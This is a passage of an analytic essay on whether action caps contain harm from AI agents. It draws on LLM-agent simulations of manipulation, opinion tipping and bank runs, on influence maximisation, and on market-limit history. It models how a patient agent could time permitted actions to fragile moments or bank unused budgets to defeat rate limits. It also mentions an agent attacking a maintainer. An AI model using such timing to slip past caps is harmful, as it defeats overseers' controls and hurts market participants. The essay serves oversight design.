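Nobody can rerun 7 April 2025 without Hammer Capital's post, but an experimenter can run a simulated society repeatedly, with the same friendships and the same private news each time. If she adds a few troublemakers to only one of two runs, she can attribute the difference between them to the troublemakers. Repeating the comparison in many slightly different societies shows how often a small disturbance has a large effect. Researchers now build such societies partly or wholly out of AI agents that run on language models. How much we can learn about real markets from these simulations depends on how closely the simulated traders resemble real ones.

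### A market with a few manipulators

*WolfSociety* (Zhang, Lu-Liang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a pump-and-dump fraud. Between 100 and 2,000 agents trade in one market for 30 days and exchange messages over a social network, with an average of about eight contacts each. The harmful agents buy a thinly traded asset in the first five days, promote it for the next ten, and then sell to the agents who believed them. The other agents, who range from cautious to aggressive, weigh their own imprecise information against the messages they receive, and their trades change the prices everyone sees in later rounds.

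Each day gets a severity score,

min(*q*/0.55, max(*d*/0.21, *L*/0.85)),

where *q* measures how widely the harmful messages have spread, *d* how distorted the price is, and *L* how scarce willing buyers and sellers have become. The society has collapsed if the score reaches 1 on any day, so a rumour that everyone hears is not enough unless the market also suffers. Zhang and colleagues ran each combination of size and harmful share 12 times, and estimated the share at which half the runs collapse.

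| Agents in the society | Harmful share for a 50% chance of collapse | Harmful agents needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.7% | 5 |
| 200 | 3.6% | 7 |
| 300 | 3.7% | 11 |
| 500 | 3.4% | 17 |
| 1,000 | 3.0% | 30 |
| 2,000 | 2.2% | 44 |

The society grows twentyfold down the table, but the number of harmful agents needed grows only about ninefold, so the number rises while the share falls. A further set of runs helps to explain why. Zhang and colleagues fixed the number of harmful agents, *K*, and varied the size of the society, *N*. Short of collapse, the worst day's severity was roughly proportional to

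*K*^1.68 / *N*^0.89.

Doubling the size of the society therefore cuts the severity by nearly half if the number of manipulators stays the same. Five manipulators with eight contacts each can reach 40 agents directly, which is 40 per cent of a society of 100 but only 2 per cent of a society of 2,000. The decline was similar whether or not liquidity grew with the society, so the larger market's greater depth does not explain it.

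Doubling the number of manipulators, however, more than triples the severity, perhaps because an agent who hears the same tip from several sources is more likely to act on it. About 45 per cent more manipulators are therefore enough to make up for a society twice as large. This rule gets the direction right but underestimates the number needed, predicting about 23 harmful agents for a society of 2,000 rather than 44.

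The falling share is the less secure of the two results. The boundaries for 1,000 and 2,000 agents are the highest harmful shares that the researchers tested at those sizes. To produce those estimates, exactly six of the 12 runs must have collapsed, and with one fewer collapse there would have been no boundary to report. Zhang and colleagues also chose the three cutoffs and don't claim they match anything a regulator uses. When they made all three 10 per cent stricter, the two largest societies no longer reached a 50 per cent chance of collapse within the tested range.

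### Reach mattered more than conformity

When Zhang and colleagues doubled each agent's average number of contacts, the boundary fell by 1.7 percentage points, to about half its usual level. When they made agents follow social information more strongly, the agents' actions depended more on the messages they received, but the boundary moved by only 0.3 points, which is indistinguishable from no change. Agents that follow social information more strongly still can't act on a rumour that never reaches them, and they may also follow the many neighbours who are ignoring the rumour.

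Two other tests support this conclusion. In one, agents saw prices from a matching run without manipulation, so distorted prices could not influence their decisions. The boundary hardly changed. In the other, harmful messages could travel only one step from their source, and at every share tested, fewer than half of the runs collapsed. The collapses therefore depended on agents passing the messages on, and very little on the price feedback that drives a margin spiral, so *WolfSociety* is better evidence about rumours among traders than about crashes.

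The one-step limit is the most useful of these results for anyone who sets caps, but instead of capping the harmful agents, it restricts what everyone else can do with their messages.

### Whether one capped agent could do it

In this market, one agent with an ordinary audience is not enough to make a collapse likely. Even the smallest society needed about five manipulators promoting the asset for ten days to reach a 50% chance of collapse. This is evidence against the idea that any single capped agent could easily upset a large system.

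But one operator may run many agents. If the pattern held up to a society of a million agents, 500 times larger than any that Zhang and colleagues tested, about 5,500 harmful agents (roughly half of one per cent) would be enough, and each could stay within its own cap.

In a second scenario, the manipulators were influencers with a large following. Collapse went from rare to common as the share of harmful agents rose from 0.3 to 1 per cent, or from one to three agents in a society of 300, even though this scenario required more market damage to count as a collapse. Faking trading volume by trading with oneself never caused a collapse at shares of up to 12 per cent. The type of action and the size of the audience can therefore matter more than the number of agents.

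### Conventions that a minority can overturn

In the human experiment on naming faces, a committed minority of about 25 per cent could change a group's convention. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran a similar game with language models. Agents play in random pairs. Each picks a letter, and both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Agents remember only their last few rounds and don't know that they belong to a group. Groups of 24 nevertheless agreed on one letter, usually within about 15 rounds.

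When the agents had only two letters to choose from, they had no significant preference at the start, but the groups settled on one letter far more often than the other. The preference came from how agents responded to their history, so testing a single agent with no history would not reveal it. One version of Meta's Llama model chose M 55 per cent of the time after it had played Q with a partner who played M, then M with a partner who played Q. With the letters in that history swapped, an unbiased model would have chosen Q 55 per cent of the time, but this one chose Q only 15 per cent of the time.

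The number of committed agents needed to overturn a convention varied with the model and with which letter the group had settled on. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the letter they favoured less without any committed agents. In a group of 48 Llama 3 agents that had settled on the letter they favoured less, one committed agent, or 2 per cent of the group, was enough. A group of Llama 2 agents gave up its favoured letter only when committed agents made up 67 per cent of the group.

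One committed agent changed a whole population that was already close to switching. With the next version of the same model, the population would have switched without that agent. An observer might still have credited the agent with great influence. In the terms used for market crashes, the agent was only the trigger, and the models' hidden bias was the underlying condition.

### When the majority holds a view that few would choose

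De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied opinions instead of letters. Each agent supports one of two positions, such as more or less immigration. One agent at a time sees what all the others support and then chooses again, with no memory of its earlier choice. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, a single formula described the choices well in almost every case. The chance of choosing opinion A is

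½ × {1 + tanh[*β*(*m* + *h*)]},

where *m* is the share of agents who support A minus the share who support B, *β* is how strongly agents follow the majority, and *h* is their own lean towards A. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1.

Suppose *β* is 2 and *h* is 0.2. In an evenly divided group, an agent then chooses A 69 per cent of the time, and the group soon supports A almost unanimously. But if more than about 72 per cent start out supporting B, the formula implies that the group settles at about 94 per cent support for B, the opinion each agent is less inclined to choose. De Marzo and colleagues call this collective misalignment, meaning that the group has gone against its members' inclination, whether or not B is the worse opinion. A group can get stuck on the opinion its members are less inclined to choose if *β* is above 1 and *h* is small enough. That was true of more than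 60 per cent of the opinion pairs for one of Google's Gemma models and about 30 per cent for a small version of GPT-5.

De Marzo and colleagues then added stubborn agents who always support one side, and later removed them. By their formula, moving a group of 50 in the example above from A to B would take about 20 stubborn supporters of B, and the group would stay at B after they left. Moving it back would take only about two stubborn supporters of A. This difference helps explain their headline claim that fewer than 10 per cent can be enough. They make that claim only for some cases, and in the case they illustrate, they added 35 stubborn agents to 50 ordinary ones. On a question about energy, the group returned to its original view once the stubborn agents had gone, even when 225 had been added.

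Agents in this model respond to the opinions they see, so a few agents who post constantly can look like a large group. A cap on how often each agent can post would help against that, but it would do nothing about a group that is already stuck on an opinion, because the group no longer needs the stubborn agents to stay there.

### Bank runs that nobody starts

Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, simulated a bank with 15 language-model depositors that would survive if they didn't withdraw their money. In each of 12 rounds, the depositors saw the bank's state from the previous round and could withdraw. They couldn't talk to one another, and nobody told any of them to cause trouble. The bank still failed in 77 per cent of runs.

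Each depositor only withdrew its own money, as a real customer may do at any time, so there was no harmful act for a cap to prevent. A restriction that the other depositors could see did help. When depositors could form a coalition whose members gave up the right to withdraw without notice, the failure rate fell to 26 per cent. Among depositors outside the coalition, the average chance of withdrawing stayed near 20 per cent a round instead of rising towards 53. A limit on actions can therefore reduce a system's gain if it covers enough members and the rest know about it.

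Fu and colleagues deliberately set the bank's finances close to the point between survival and failure, so the 77 per cent does not estimate how fragile banks would be if AI agents managed deposits. The bank still failed in most simulations when they made conditions easier. Their method may also have started some of the bank runs. Each depositor gave a probability of withdrawing, and the computer used it to draw the decision at random. Even if all 15 depositors gave a probability of only 5 per cent in every round, about seven would withdraw at some point during the 12 rounds, and the others would see the bank weaken.

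Rajan and Ruaño (2026), in *Social Contagion and Bank Runs*, modelled Silicon Valley Bank, First Republic and a safer regional bank, with 50 depositors each and a social network based on Twitter data from March 2023. They ran the simulation with the links between depositors switched on and off, 20 times for each setting.

| Links switched on | Runs in which First Republic failed |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
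| General alarm spreading from Silicon Valley Bank | 5% |
| Messages between depositors | 5% |
| Customers shared by both banks | 20% |
| Shared customers and messages | 65% |
| All three | 85% |

The three channels look fairly harmless individually, but a safety test that examined each one separately would have missed most of the danger, which appears when the channels act together.

Rajan and Ruaño also report a sharp tipping point when about 10 per cent of the alarm at one bank spills over to the other. Their figures support this only loosely, because First Republic failed in just 35 to 55 per cent of simulations at a spillover of 15 per cent. The model also reproduces the order in which the banks failed, but this confirms it less than it seems to, because the researchers scripted Silicon Valley Bank's decline and set the regional bank's exposure to the alarm much lower than First Republic's.

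### Artificial depositors and real ones

These simulations could be evidence about people, with language models as stand-ins, or about future markets in which AI agents make the decisions. Their weaknesses are different for each use.

The models are too alike to be good stand-ins for people. Rajan and Ruaño compared their model with volunteers in a laboratory bank run. It responded to danger in the same direction as people did, but its choices varied less. Variation matters a great deal in a threshold model. If all 100 people in Granovetter's square had a threshold of 10, nine rioters would have no effect and ten would bring in everyone else. A population of near-copies should therefore be unusually calm or unusually explosive. The bank runs of Fu and colleagues fit this. Without coalitions, four of the seven models lost the bank in all five runs, one saved it in all five, and only two had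 mixed results.

The simulated depositors may also be more nervous than real ones. In Rajan and Ruaño's main run, 34.5 per cent of the insured depositors withdrew, although insurance gave them little reason to. According to payments data from 2023 cited in the same paper, the real outflows came from a small number of large depositors.

How much models conform depends heavily on the set-up. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), twelve models answered questions after seeing a majority give a wrong answer. Models conformed about 14 per cent of the time when the majority came from their own arbitrarily assigned group and they answered at once, and 7 per cent when they reasoned step by step. They conformed only 3 or 4 per cent of the time when the majority came from the other group. The commercial models that De Marzo and colleagues tested had little or no room to reason and saw only the others' opinions,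 so their results may overstate conformity. But reasoning does not reliably protect models from their peers' influence. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026) found that an agent became less accurate as more of its five peers turned adversarial, and that a reasoning model was similarly susceptible.

Simulated agents must resemble the agents that people will deploy, though not people themselves, to provide evidence about future AI markets. *WolfSociety* has very few language-model agents, at most five in a society of 100 and ten in a society of 2,000. The rest follow fixed rules. Replacing the language model with any of five others made little difference, which is unsurprising when so few agents use it. Even a version with no language models gave the same general pattern. The rules matter much more. When Zhang and colleagues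 replaced their whole market with a simple threshold model like Watts's, the number of harmful agents needed in a society of 2,000 fell from 44 to four.

When language models make all the decisions, results vary greatly between models. Even the coalitions that rescued Fu and colleagues' bank worked in every run for five models, but in only one run out of ten for two versions of GPT. In the letter game, larger groups behave differently from small ones in ways that depend on the model, according to *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025). A developer therefore can't test 24 agents and assume that 2,000 will behave the same way, or assume that last year's safety margin still holds after a model update.

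The simulations also leave out much of what stops a real panic. Fu and colleagues' bank has no deposit insurance or central bank behind it, and no journalist calls the White House to check a rumour. On the other hand, a simulation of 30 days or 12 rounds is too short to reveal a weakness that builds up over years. In the bank and opinion experiments, all agents in a society also run on the same model. A real market would mix several models with people. That mixture could be safer because its members differ, or less safe because one model that is quick to withdraw money could start a run that the others join.

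## Whether a capable agent can choose the moment when a small action does most

The manipulators in *WolfSociety* followed a fixed timetable, regardless of the state of the market. An agent that can wait could act only when people are likely to react strongly. How much this weakens an action cap depends on how much the gain varies from day to day and how well the agent can tell high-gain days from low-gain ones.

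### Average gain and largest gain

Suppose that an order has a gain of 2 on 364 days of the year and 1,000 on the remaining day, when a large fund is close to having to sell. An order on a random day has an average gain of

(364 × 2 + 1,000) / 365 ≈ 4.7.

An agent that recognises the one bad day and waits for it gets 1,000 from an order of the same size.

A developer who tests the agent for a month will probably not even measure the average gain. A 30-day test misses the bad day 92 per cent of the time, and the measured gain is then 2. Based on that measurement, a developer who wants other people's response to stay within $1,000 a day would cap the agent's actions at $500 a day, but that cap permits a response of $500,000 on the bad day.

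The agent doesn't need to be a good forecaster. Suppose it has a warning signal that never misses the bad day but is right only one time in ten. If it acts on one warning, its average gain is

0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 2 ≈ 102,

more than 20 times the gain on a random day. But being right one time in ten is harder than it sounds when bad days are so rare. A signal that catches the bad day 90 per cent of the time and raises a false alarm on only 5 per cent of ordinary days would give about 18 false alarms a year. It would be right about one time in 21, for an average gain of 49.

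### Rate limits and unused budgets

A limit on the number of actions works well against an agent that acts on random days, but much less well against one that recognises the bad day, as the table shows for orders of $1 each.

| Limit | Average total response in a year, random days | Total response in a year, agent that recognises the bad day |
|---|---|---|
| One order a day | $1,728 | $1,728 |
| One a week | $246 | $1,102 |
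| One a month | $57 | $1,022 |
| One a year | $4.70 | $1,000 |

The patient agent, shown in the last column, saves each week's or month's order for the bad day, and places it on the final day if the bad day hasn't come by then. Moving from one order a day to one a year cuts the random agent's total by 99.7 per cent and the patient agent's by 42 per cent.

An unsure agent falls between the two. With the signal that is right one time in ten, it gets ten warnings a year. If it is allowed to act on all ten, it is certain to catch the bad day. A limit of one action cuts its chance to one in ten. Strict limits on the number of actions therefore help most against an agent that has some idea of when to act but still needs several attempts.

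Letting unused budget carry over makes matters worse. If an agent may spend $200 a day and saves its allowance for a year, it has $73,000 to spend on the bad day. At a gain of 1,000, the response would be $73 million instead of $200,000, although the gain would probably fall as the order grew. Coinbase's limit over a rolling 24 hours does not accumulate in this way. The money in a Robinhood agent's separate account does, because whatever the agent hasn't spent is still there. The budget that best protects the owner's savings therefore does nothing to spread the agent's trades over time. (A cap that tightened when the market became fragile would help, if whoever set it could recognise the bad day as early as the agent does.)

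### Choosing whom to influence

An agent can also choose its audience. Influence maximisation is the problem of picking a few people so that a behaviour spreads from them to as many others as possible. *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network* (Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos, 2003) studies this problem in models where, for example, each new adopter gets one chance to persuade each contact. Finding the best group of *k* people is NP-hard, which means no known method does it quickly in every large network. But picking people one at a time, each time adding the person who most increases the expected spread, comes close to the best result.

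The result is always at least about 63 per cent as good as the best possible group, because returns diminish. The audiences of the chosen people overlap, so each new person adds less than they would have added earlier. It follows that each pick closes at least 1/*k* of the remaining gap to the best result. After *k* picks, the share of the gap that remains is at most

(1 − 1/*k*)^*k*,

which is always below 1/*e*, or about 37 per cent.

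The guarantee applies when thresholds are random and we average over them. It disappears when they are fixed, for example if everyone adopts once half of their contacts have. Then the first nine people chosen may have no effect until a tenth is added, so picking the best next person doesn't show the agent where to start. Kempe and colleagues show that no fast algorithm can guarantee a useful share of the best result in such models unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The agent therefore has the least mathematical assurance of choosing well in systems with a sharp tipping point, where one more act can have the largest effect.

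They also simulated the spread of a behaviour among 10,748 physicists linked by joint papers. In the threshold version, their method reached about 18 per cent more people than choosing the physicists with the most links. Changing how readily people passed the behaviour on had a far larger effect. When each link had a 1 per cent chance of passing it on, each chosen person brought in about three others on average. At 10 per cent, one well-chosen person reached almost a quarter of the network, and choosing more people added little. If people's readiness to pass things on varies that much over time, an agent would gain more from choosing when to act than from choosing whom to target. But the researchers assumed these probabilities rather than measuring them.

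### One large trader and a currency

The closest published theory for markets concerns attacks on a fixed exchange rate. *Does One Soros Make a Difference?* (Corsetti, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2004) models one large trader and many small ones who each decide whether to bet against a currency. The bet costs *t* and pays 1 if the government gives up its fixed rate, which happens if the share of traders' money bet against the currency is at least *θ*, the strength of the economy. Each trader has a slightly inaccurate private estimate of *θ*, as in the global games used to study bank runs.

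If all traders are small and their estimates are nearly accurate, the fixed rate fails when *θ* is below 1 − *t*, which is 0.6 if *t* is 0.4. The table uses the paper's formulas to show the strength, *θ*, below which the fixed rate fails when a large trader has 10 per cent of the money.

| | Large trader knows far more than the others | Large trader knows far less |
|---|---|---|
| Others can't see what he does | 0.64 | 0.60 |
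| Others see him attack | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Others see him stay out | 0.00 | 0.54 |

The trader's money moves the threshold by at most 0.04 when he acts unseen. If the others can see him and know that he is far better informed, they ignore their own estimates and copy him, so the currency falls whenever an attack could succeed. His size doesn't appear in the formula for that case, so capping the size of his trades would achieve nothing. Keeping his position secret would remove most of the effect.

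Other traders copy the large trader partly because he would lose money if the attack failed. An AI agent risks no money by posting, so its posts should be less convincing unless it already has a reputation for being right. The model also assumes that the large trader gains if the currency falls. According to Corsetti and colleagues, a large investor with savings in the country could make an attack less likely.

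The evidence on large traders is mixed. An international study group could not agree on whether they played a pivotal role in the Asian crisis of 1997, and an earlier International Monetary Fund study concluded that hedge funds had followed other investors rather than led them. Statistical work found that large traders' positions helped to predict exchange rate volatility, but did not find that the traders consistently made money. If professionals with billions at stake could reliably choose the moment when a trade would have the most effect, they should have made consistent profits.

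### Trading on someone else's forced sale

A forced sale is one moment that other traders can recognise, because they may know that a rival has run short of money. *Predatory Trading* (Brunnermeier and Pedersen, 2005) gives an example in which two large traders each hold 8 shares at a price of 116, and each share sold lowers the price by 1. One of them has to sell everything. The other sells his own 8 shares at the same time, which drives the price down to 100, compared with 108 if he had waited until the sale was over. He then buys 10 shares as the price recovers to 110.

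The distressed trader receives an average of 108 a share instead of 112, so he loses 32, which the other trader gains. The price falls by 2 for each share he sells, twice what he would have expected from sales in normal times. Brunnermeier and Pedersen warn that large traders may therefore underestimate their costs if they base their estimates on ordinary days. The developer in the earlier example makes the same mistake.

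Competition weakens the effect, because each rival wants to buy back before the others do. The excess fall shrinks as the number of rivals grows, and if they have enough idle money, they start buying at once and there is no excess fall. The theory therefore implies that the bad days are those when a large holder has to sell, few others know it and spare money is scarce. An agent with a few thousand dollars could profit on such a day, but its own trades would add almost nothing to the fall. To do serious damage, it would have to push the large holder into selling.

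### Sterling in September 1992

In 1992 Britain belonged to the Exchange Rate Mechanism (ERM), whose members kept their currencies within set limits of one another. The pound was overvalued and the economy was in recession. Raising interest rates would have supported the pound but hurt people with mortgages, so the government hesitated. On 16 September the Bank of England sold $22 billion of its reserves within hours, and Britain left the ERM.

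Naef (2022), in *Britain's Last Currency Crisis*, measures the pressure on each currency with an index that combines changes in its exchange rate, its interest rate and the central bank's purchases. On the Monday before the crisis, the index for the pound was in line with the previous 20 days. On the Tuesday it was higher, but still lower than three weeks earlier. On the Wednesday it was 35 standard deviations from its average, which made it the worst day for any of 12 European currencies between 1986 and 1995. By the same index, Italy, Spain and Portugal looked more likely to have a crisis.

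The trigger was probably a remark by Helmut Schlesinger, the president of Germany's central bank. On Tuesday evening, after the London market had closed, he told two newspapers that a broader change in exchange rates would have been more effective than the previous weekend's devaluation of the Italian lira, and that he could not rule out further pressure. A summary was on the newswires by 8 p.m., and the pound fell through its lower limit before London reopened. Naef found no record of any other event in those hours that could explain the collapse. Others think investors learned nothing new from the remark and that economic weaknesses would have caused the crisis anyway.

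Schlesinger did not trade, but he fits the model of the visible, well-informed trader better than George Soros, the most famous speculator against the pound. Investors had reason to think Schlesinger knew how far Germany would go to defend other currencies. His remark shows how large an effect one sentence can have at a bad moment. It does not show that anyone chose the moment, since he later wrote that he regretted the remark.

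Soros came closer to choosing the moment. He met Schlesinger on 8 September and left convinced that the lira and the pound would soon fall. The Independent puts his profit at £1 billion, while the Treasury's best estimate of the cost of defending the pound was £3.3 billion, according to Central Banking's *Cost of UK's fight to stay in ERM*. He recognised that the pound was fragile when the index did not show it. But a profit that large required a position worth billions, which no ordinary cap would allow, and he didn't need to know the day the pound would fall because he could hold his position until it did.

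We remember his bet because it succeeded. The crisis then spread to France, but the franc narrowly survived with more support from Germany, so anyone who had judged it just as sure to fall was wrong.

### Predicting what will spread

*Everyone's an Influencer* (Bakshy, Hofman and colleagues, 2011) gives a broader test than one famous bet, using data on 74 million events in which links spread among 1.6 million Twitter users. The largest cascades tended to start with people who had many followers and whose earlier posts had spread, but predictions of which particular person or link would start one were unreliable. Under a wide range of assumptions about what each person would charge, the cheapest way to spread a message was to recruit many people of average or below-average influence. This strategy takes many actions, so a cap on the number of actions would restrict it.

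MIT Sloan describes a study in which using real network data improved influence maximisation by up to 87 per cent. The people selected were less well connected and less central than the usual choices, so an agent with such data might gain a lot from accounts that nobody thinks of as influential.

Predictions improve once something has begun to spread. *Can Cascades Be Predicted?* (Cheng, Adamic and colleagues, 2014) predicted whether photos reshared on Facebook would double their current number of reshares. About half do, so guessing is right half the time, but the paper's method was right about 80 per cent of the time. The speed of the early reshares was among the best clues.

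Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring Limits to Prediction in Complex Social Systems*, tried to predict how large a cascade on Twitter would be before it began. Even with a very large dataset on users, content and past success, their best models explained less than half of the variation in cascade size. Their simulations suggest that more data would not solve the problem, because even a small error in judging how appealing a post is considerably lowers the best possible accuracy.

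A model that explains nearly half of the variation could still be very useful to an agent that only needs to beat chance. But much of such a model's predictive power comes from identifying which accounts usually do well, and that doesn't tell an agent when to act. The agent also needs to know how much difference its own act would make, which a forecast of growth doesn't show. If a photo is about to double its reshares anyway, one more reshare may add almost nothing.

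### The objection from chaos

Some predictions are impossible however capable the agent is. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) notes that small errors grow exponentially in a chaotic system. If they double every day, measuring the system a thousand times more precisely extends a useful forecast by only about ten days. Nobody can plan a pinball shot beyond a few bounces, and weather forecasts become useless after about ten days. The page argues that parts of human behaviour are unpredictable for the same reason. It dismisses as ridiculous the idea that an AI could alter one person's tone of voice and foresee a long chain of consequences ending in catastrophe.

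This is a strong argument against long chains of that kind. But as AI Impacts accepts, statistical forecasts and control by repeated adjustment are still possible in chaotic systems. Some readers who replied to *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) went further, arguing that a system's high sensitivity also lets an agent steer it with weak influences, provided that the agent keeps measuring and correcting. Others answered that the control ends when the corrections stop, and that people who respond faster can undo the corrections with less effort.

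If steering a system takes constant correction, a limit on the number of actions restricts steering directly. The limit does little to prevent a single well-timed act. To time one, the agent only has to recognise that the system is fragile, and doesn't have to predict how events will unfold. A forester can similarly tell that the woods are dry without knowing which match will start a fire.

An agent should find it easier to recognise a fragile situation than to forecast its outcome, because a small action usually has the most effect when the outcome is hardest to predict. Suppose a rumour raises the chance of a run on a bank from 50 to 62 per cent. In a standard statistical model (logistic regression), the same rumour would raise the chance only from 1 to 1.6 per cent at a safe bank, and from 99 to 99.4 per cent at a bank where a run was already almost certain. The agent therefore has to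 find a bank where a run is about as likely as not, but doesn't have to predict whether one will happen.

But the agent is then gambling, because even at the best moment in this example, the rumour changes the outcome only 12 times in 100. Other people may also notice the fragility. AI Impacts suggests that markets are best modelled as "anti-inductive", because people look for patterns and respond to them. Once a sign of danger is widely known, lenders may cut their risks or other traders may start the fall first, and the sign loses its value.

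### Warning signs of a tipping point

If fragile systems behaved differently before they tipped, an agent or a regulator could measure how fragile they were. Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009), in *Early-Warning Signals for Critical Transitions*, proposed that many do. A system close to a tipping point recovers more slowly from small disturbances, so its fluctuations become larger and last longer. In the one-line model of selling, where each dollar of unusual sales leads to *r* dollars the next day, random shocks with variance *s*² produce fluctuations with variance

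*s*² / (1 − *r*²).

This variance is 1.3*s*² when *r* is 0.5, 5.3*s*² when it is 0.9, and 50*s*² when it is 0.99. Each day's level also resembles the previous day's more closely as *r* rises. The gain in that model is 1/(1 − *r*), so anyone could in principle estimate it by watching the level, without taking any action that a cap would count.

In practice, the estimate is poor when *r* is close to 1, which is when a small action has a large effect. If *r* is 0.9, 100 days of data put it between about 0.81 and 0.99, so the gain could be anything from about 5 to nearly 80. More data would narrow the range only if *r* stayed the same during the collection.

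Researchers have seen these signals before transitions in laboratory populations and in some lakes and climate records. Critics point out that many of the historical cases were chosen because a transition had followed. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, simulated systems that were not approaching a tipping point and selected the runs that collapsed by chance. Those runs often showed the same signals before collapsing. A record of only collapses will therefore make the signals look more reliable than they are.

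Guttal and colleagues (2016) examined American, British and German share indices before major crashes and did not find the slower recovery from disturbances expected near a tipping point, although prices did become more variable. They suggest that large shocks may cause crashes instead, and warn that rising variability can give false alarms. Sterling's collapse is consistent with this, since its index was calm just beforehand. A sudden remark can push a system over its threshold with no gradual change for a statistic to detect.

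Some kinds of fragility are easier to see. Banks publish figures on some of their losses and uninsured deposits, and anyone can watch how many orders are waiting in a market. Large investors' software already uses such data to find the times when an order will move the price least. So part of the variation in gain is predictable, but this is mostly routine variation, such as the difference between quiet and busy hours, rather than the one day in a year when a fund is about to fail.

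### AI forecasters, and what agents have done so far

Language models have become good general forecasters. On ForecastBench, an ongoing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the best human forecasters were still ahead in October 2025, but the institute extrapolated from the trend that models would catch up around late 2026. Models have improved a great deal since then, and it would be unwise to assume they will stay worse than people at judging whether a bank will fail or a government will change course.

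Timing an action also requires estimating how much difference it would make on a given day, which such tests don't measure. People eventually learn whether a bank failed by June, but they never learn how much difference one post made, because nobody sees the same day without the post. Very bad days are also rare, so an agent gets few chances to learn from them. It could practise in a simulation, but simulated depositors and traders still differ greatly from real ones.

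There appears to be no public case of an AI agent that waited until a market or a crowd was fragile before taking a permitted action. The agent that attacked the matplotlib maintainer was reacting to a rejection, and Truth Terminal promoted its token repeatedly. The lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring, because a waiting agent looks idle until it acts, and a log with a single post doesn't show why the agent chose that day. A better test would be to give an agent a few permitted orders in many simulated markets, some of them fragile, and compare its gain with that of an agent that places the same orders at random times.

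## How limits have worked in markets, banks and messaging apps

Nobody has yet tested AI agents in this way, so the nearest evidence comes from limits on people and firms. Some of these limits restrict what one trader or company may do, as an action cap does. Others slow everybody down once a reaction has started, or remove people's reasons to join it. The effects of all these limits are hard to isolate, because regulators and companies usually change their rules during or just after a crisis, when much else is changing too.

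### Checks on a broker's orders

In the United States, the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to block orders before they get there if they exceed preset credit or capital limits or look like mistakes. Before this rule, some brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange with no checks. The SEC calculated that a faulty program with such access, sending 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, would place $720 million of orders in the two minutes it might take someone to notice.

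Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of American share trading, had a failure of this kind on 1 August 2012. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on an old program, which was still on the eighth server. That program sent out small orders to fill a customer's larger one, but it could no longer tell when the larger order was complete, so it kept trading. In 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight was left with $6.65 billion of unwanted positions and lost more than $460 million.

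Knight checked orders before they reached the faulty program, but it had no adequate check on the orders that came out. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to software that could stop an order. Knight lost about 7 cents for each dollar of its unwanted positions. At that rate, a $2 million position would have cost it about $140,000. An automatic stop would also have worked before anyone understood the fault. Without one, Knight's staff tried to fix the fault by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which spread the fault to them.

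This case supports capping the actor. Most of the amplification happened inside Knight's own software, where a cap can limit it, and Knight bore much of the loss. Other traders lost or gained from the price changes, which probably also came mainly from the quantity that Knight traded. In 37 stocks whose prices moved by more than 10 per cent, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading.

A limit also has to be hard to override. On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. The firm's controls blocked $255 billion of it and let $189 billion through to a trading program, according to the FCA, one of the two British regulators that fined the firm. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) describes a pop-up window that listed 711 alerts but showed only 18 at a time. The trader could dismiss all but 65 of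 the alerts without reading them. The firm's New York desk had an absolute limit on the total value of an order, but the trader's desk did not.

Less than 1 per cent of the $189 billion reached the market, because the program was designed to spread its sales over the rest of the day and the trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the order after about 15 minutes. By then the program had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and several European share indices had fallen briefly. A rate limit gives a person time to step in, even if the total it permits is far too high.

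Firms' limits can also loosen over time. *Market Access Rule* summarises inspections by FINRA, the American brokers' self-regulatory body. It mentions firms that lacked adequate procedures for reversing temporary increases in their limits, and firms that left certain types of order out of their checks.

We know about Knight and Citigroup because their limits failed. Nobody publishes a count of the errors that working limits stopped, so the cases show that a cap can contain a firm's own mistakes but not how often it does. The checks are meant to block orders that a firm can't afford or didn't intend. The firm that placed the order before the flash crash could afford it and intended it, so the checks would probably have let it through.

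### Limits on how much a trader may hold

A position limit is the most that one trader may hold in a particular futures contract. It is meant partly to prevent manipulation such as a corner, in which a trader buys more of a commodity for future delivery than the sellers can find, then charges them a high price to get out of their contracts. A corner requires a huge position, so limiting positions directly makes one harder to carry out. The CFTC (2021) applies federal limits to contracts on 25 commodities.

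Economists disagree about whether position limits also make prices steadier. Conaway (2016), in *Statement on the Commodity Futures Trading Commission Position Limits Literature Review*, published a draft review by CFTC economists of the studies that supporters and opponents of new limits relied on. The economists concluded that none of the studies settled the question, though their draft was not the agency's official view. Most studies that tested whether large positions help predict later prices found that they don't, but the results were sensitive to how researchers set up the test. Other studies found that positions and prices moved together, but this could be because both respond to the state of the economy.

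Sanders and Irwin (2014) used unusually detailed data, the daily positions of one large index fund in 13 American farm futures markets. They found no link between the fund's trading and market returns, and considered new limits unnecessary. But this result is an average over mostly ordinary days. The CFTC draft cites research suggesting that such tests may miss a larger effect in times of financial stress, much as a month of testing would usually miss the one day on which an agent's order has a gain of 1,000.

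India provides something closer to a natural experiment. Its regulator limits the combined position that all traders may hold in futures and options on one share. When the total reaches 95 per cent of the limit, nobody may open a new position until the total falls to 80 per cent. In March 2020, as the pandemic began, the regulator lowered the trigger to 50 per cent for about eight months.

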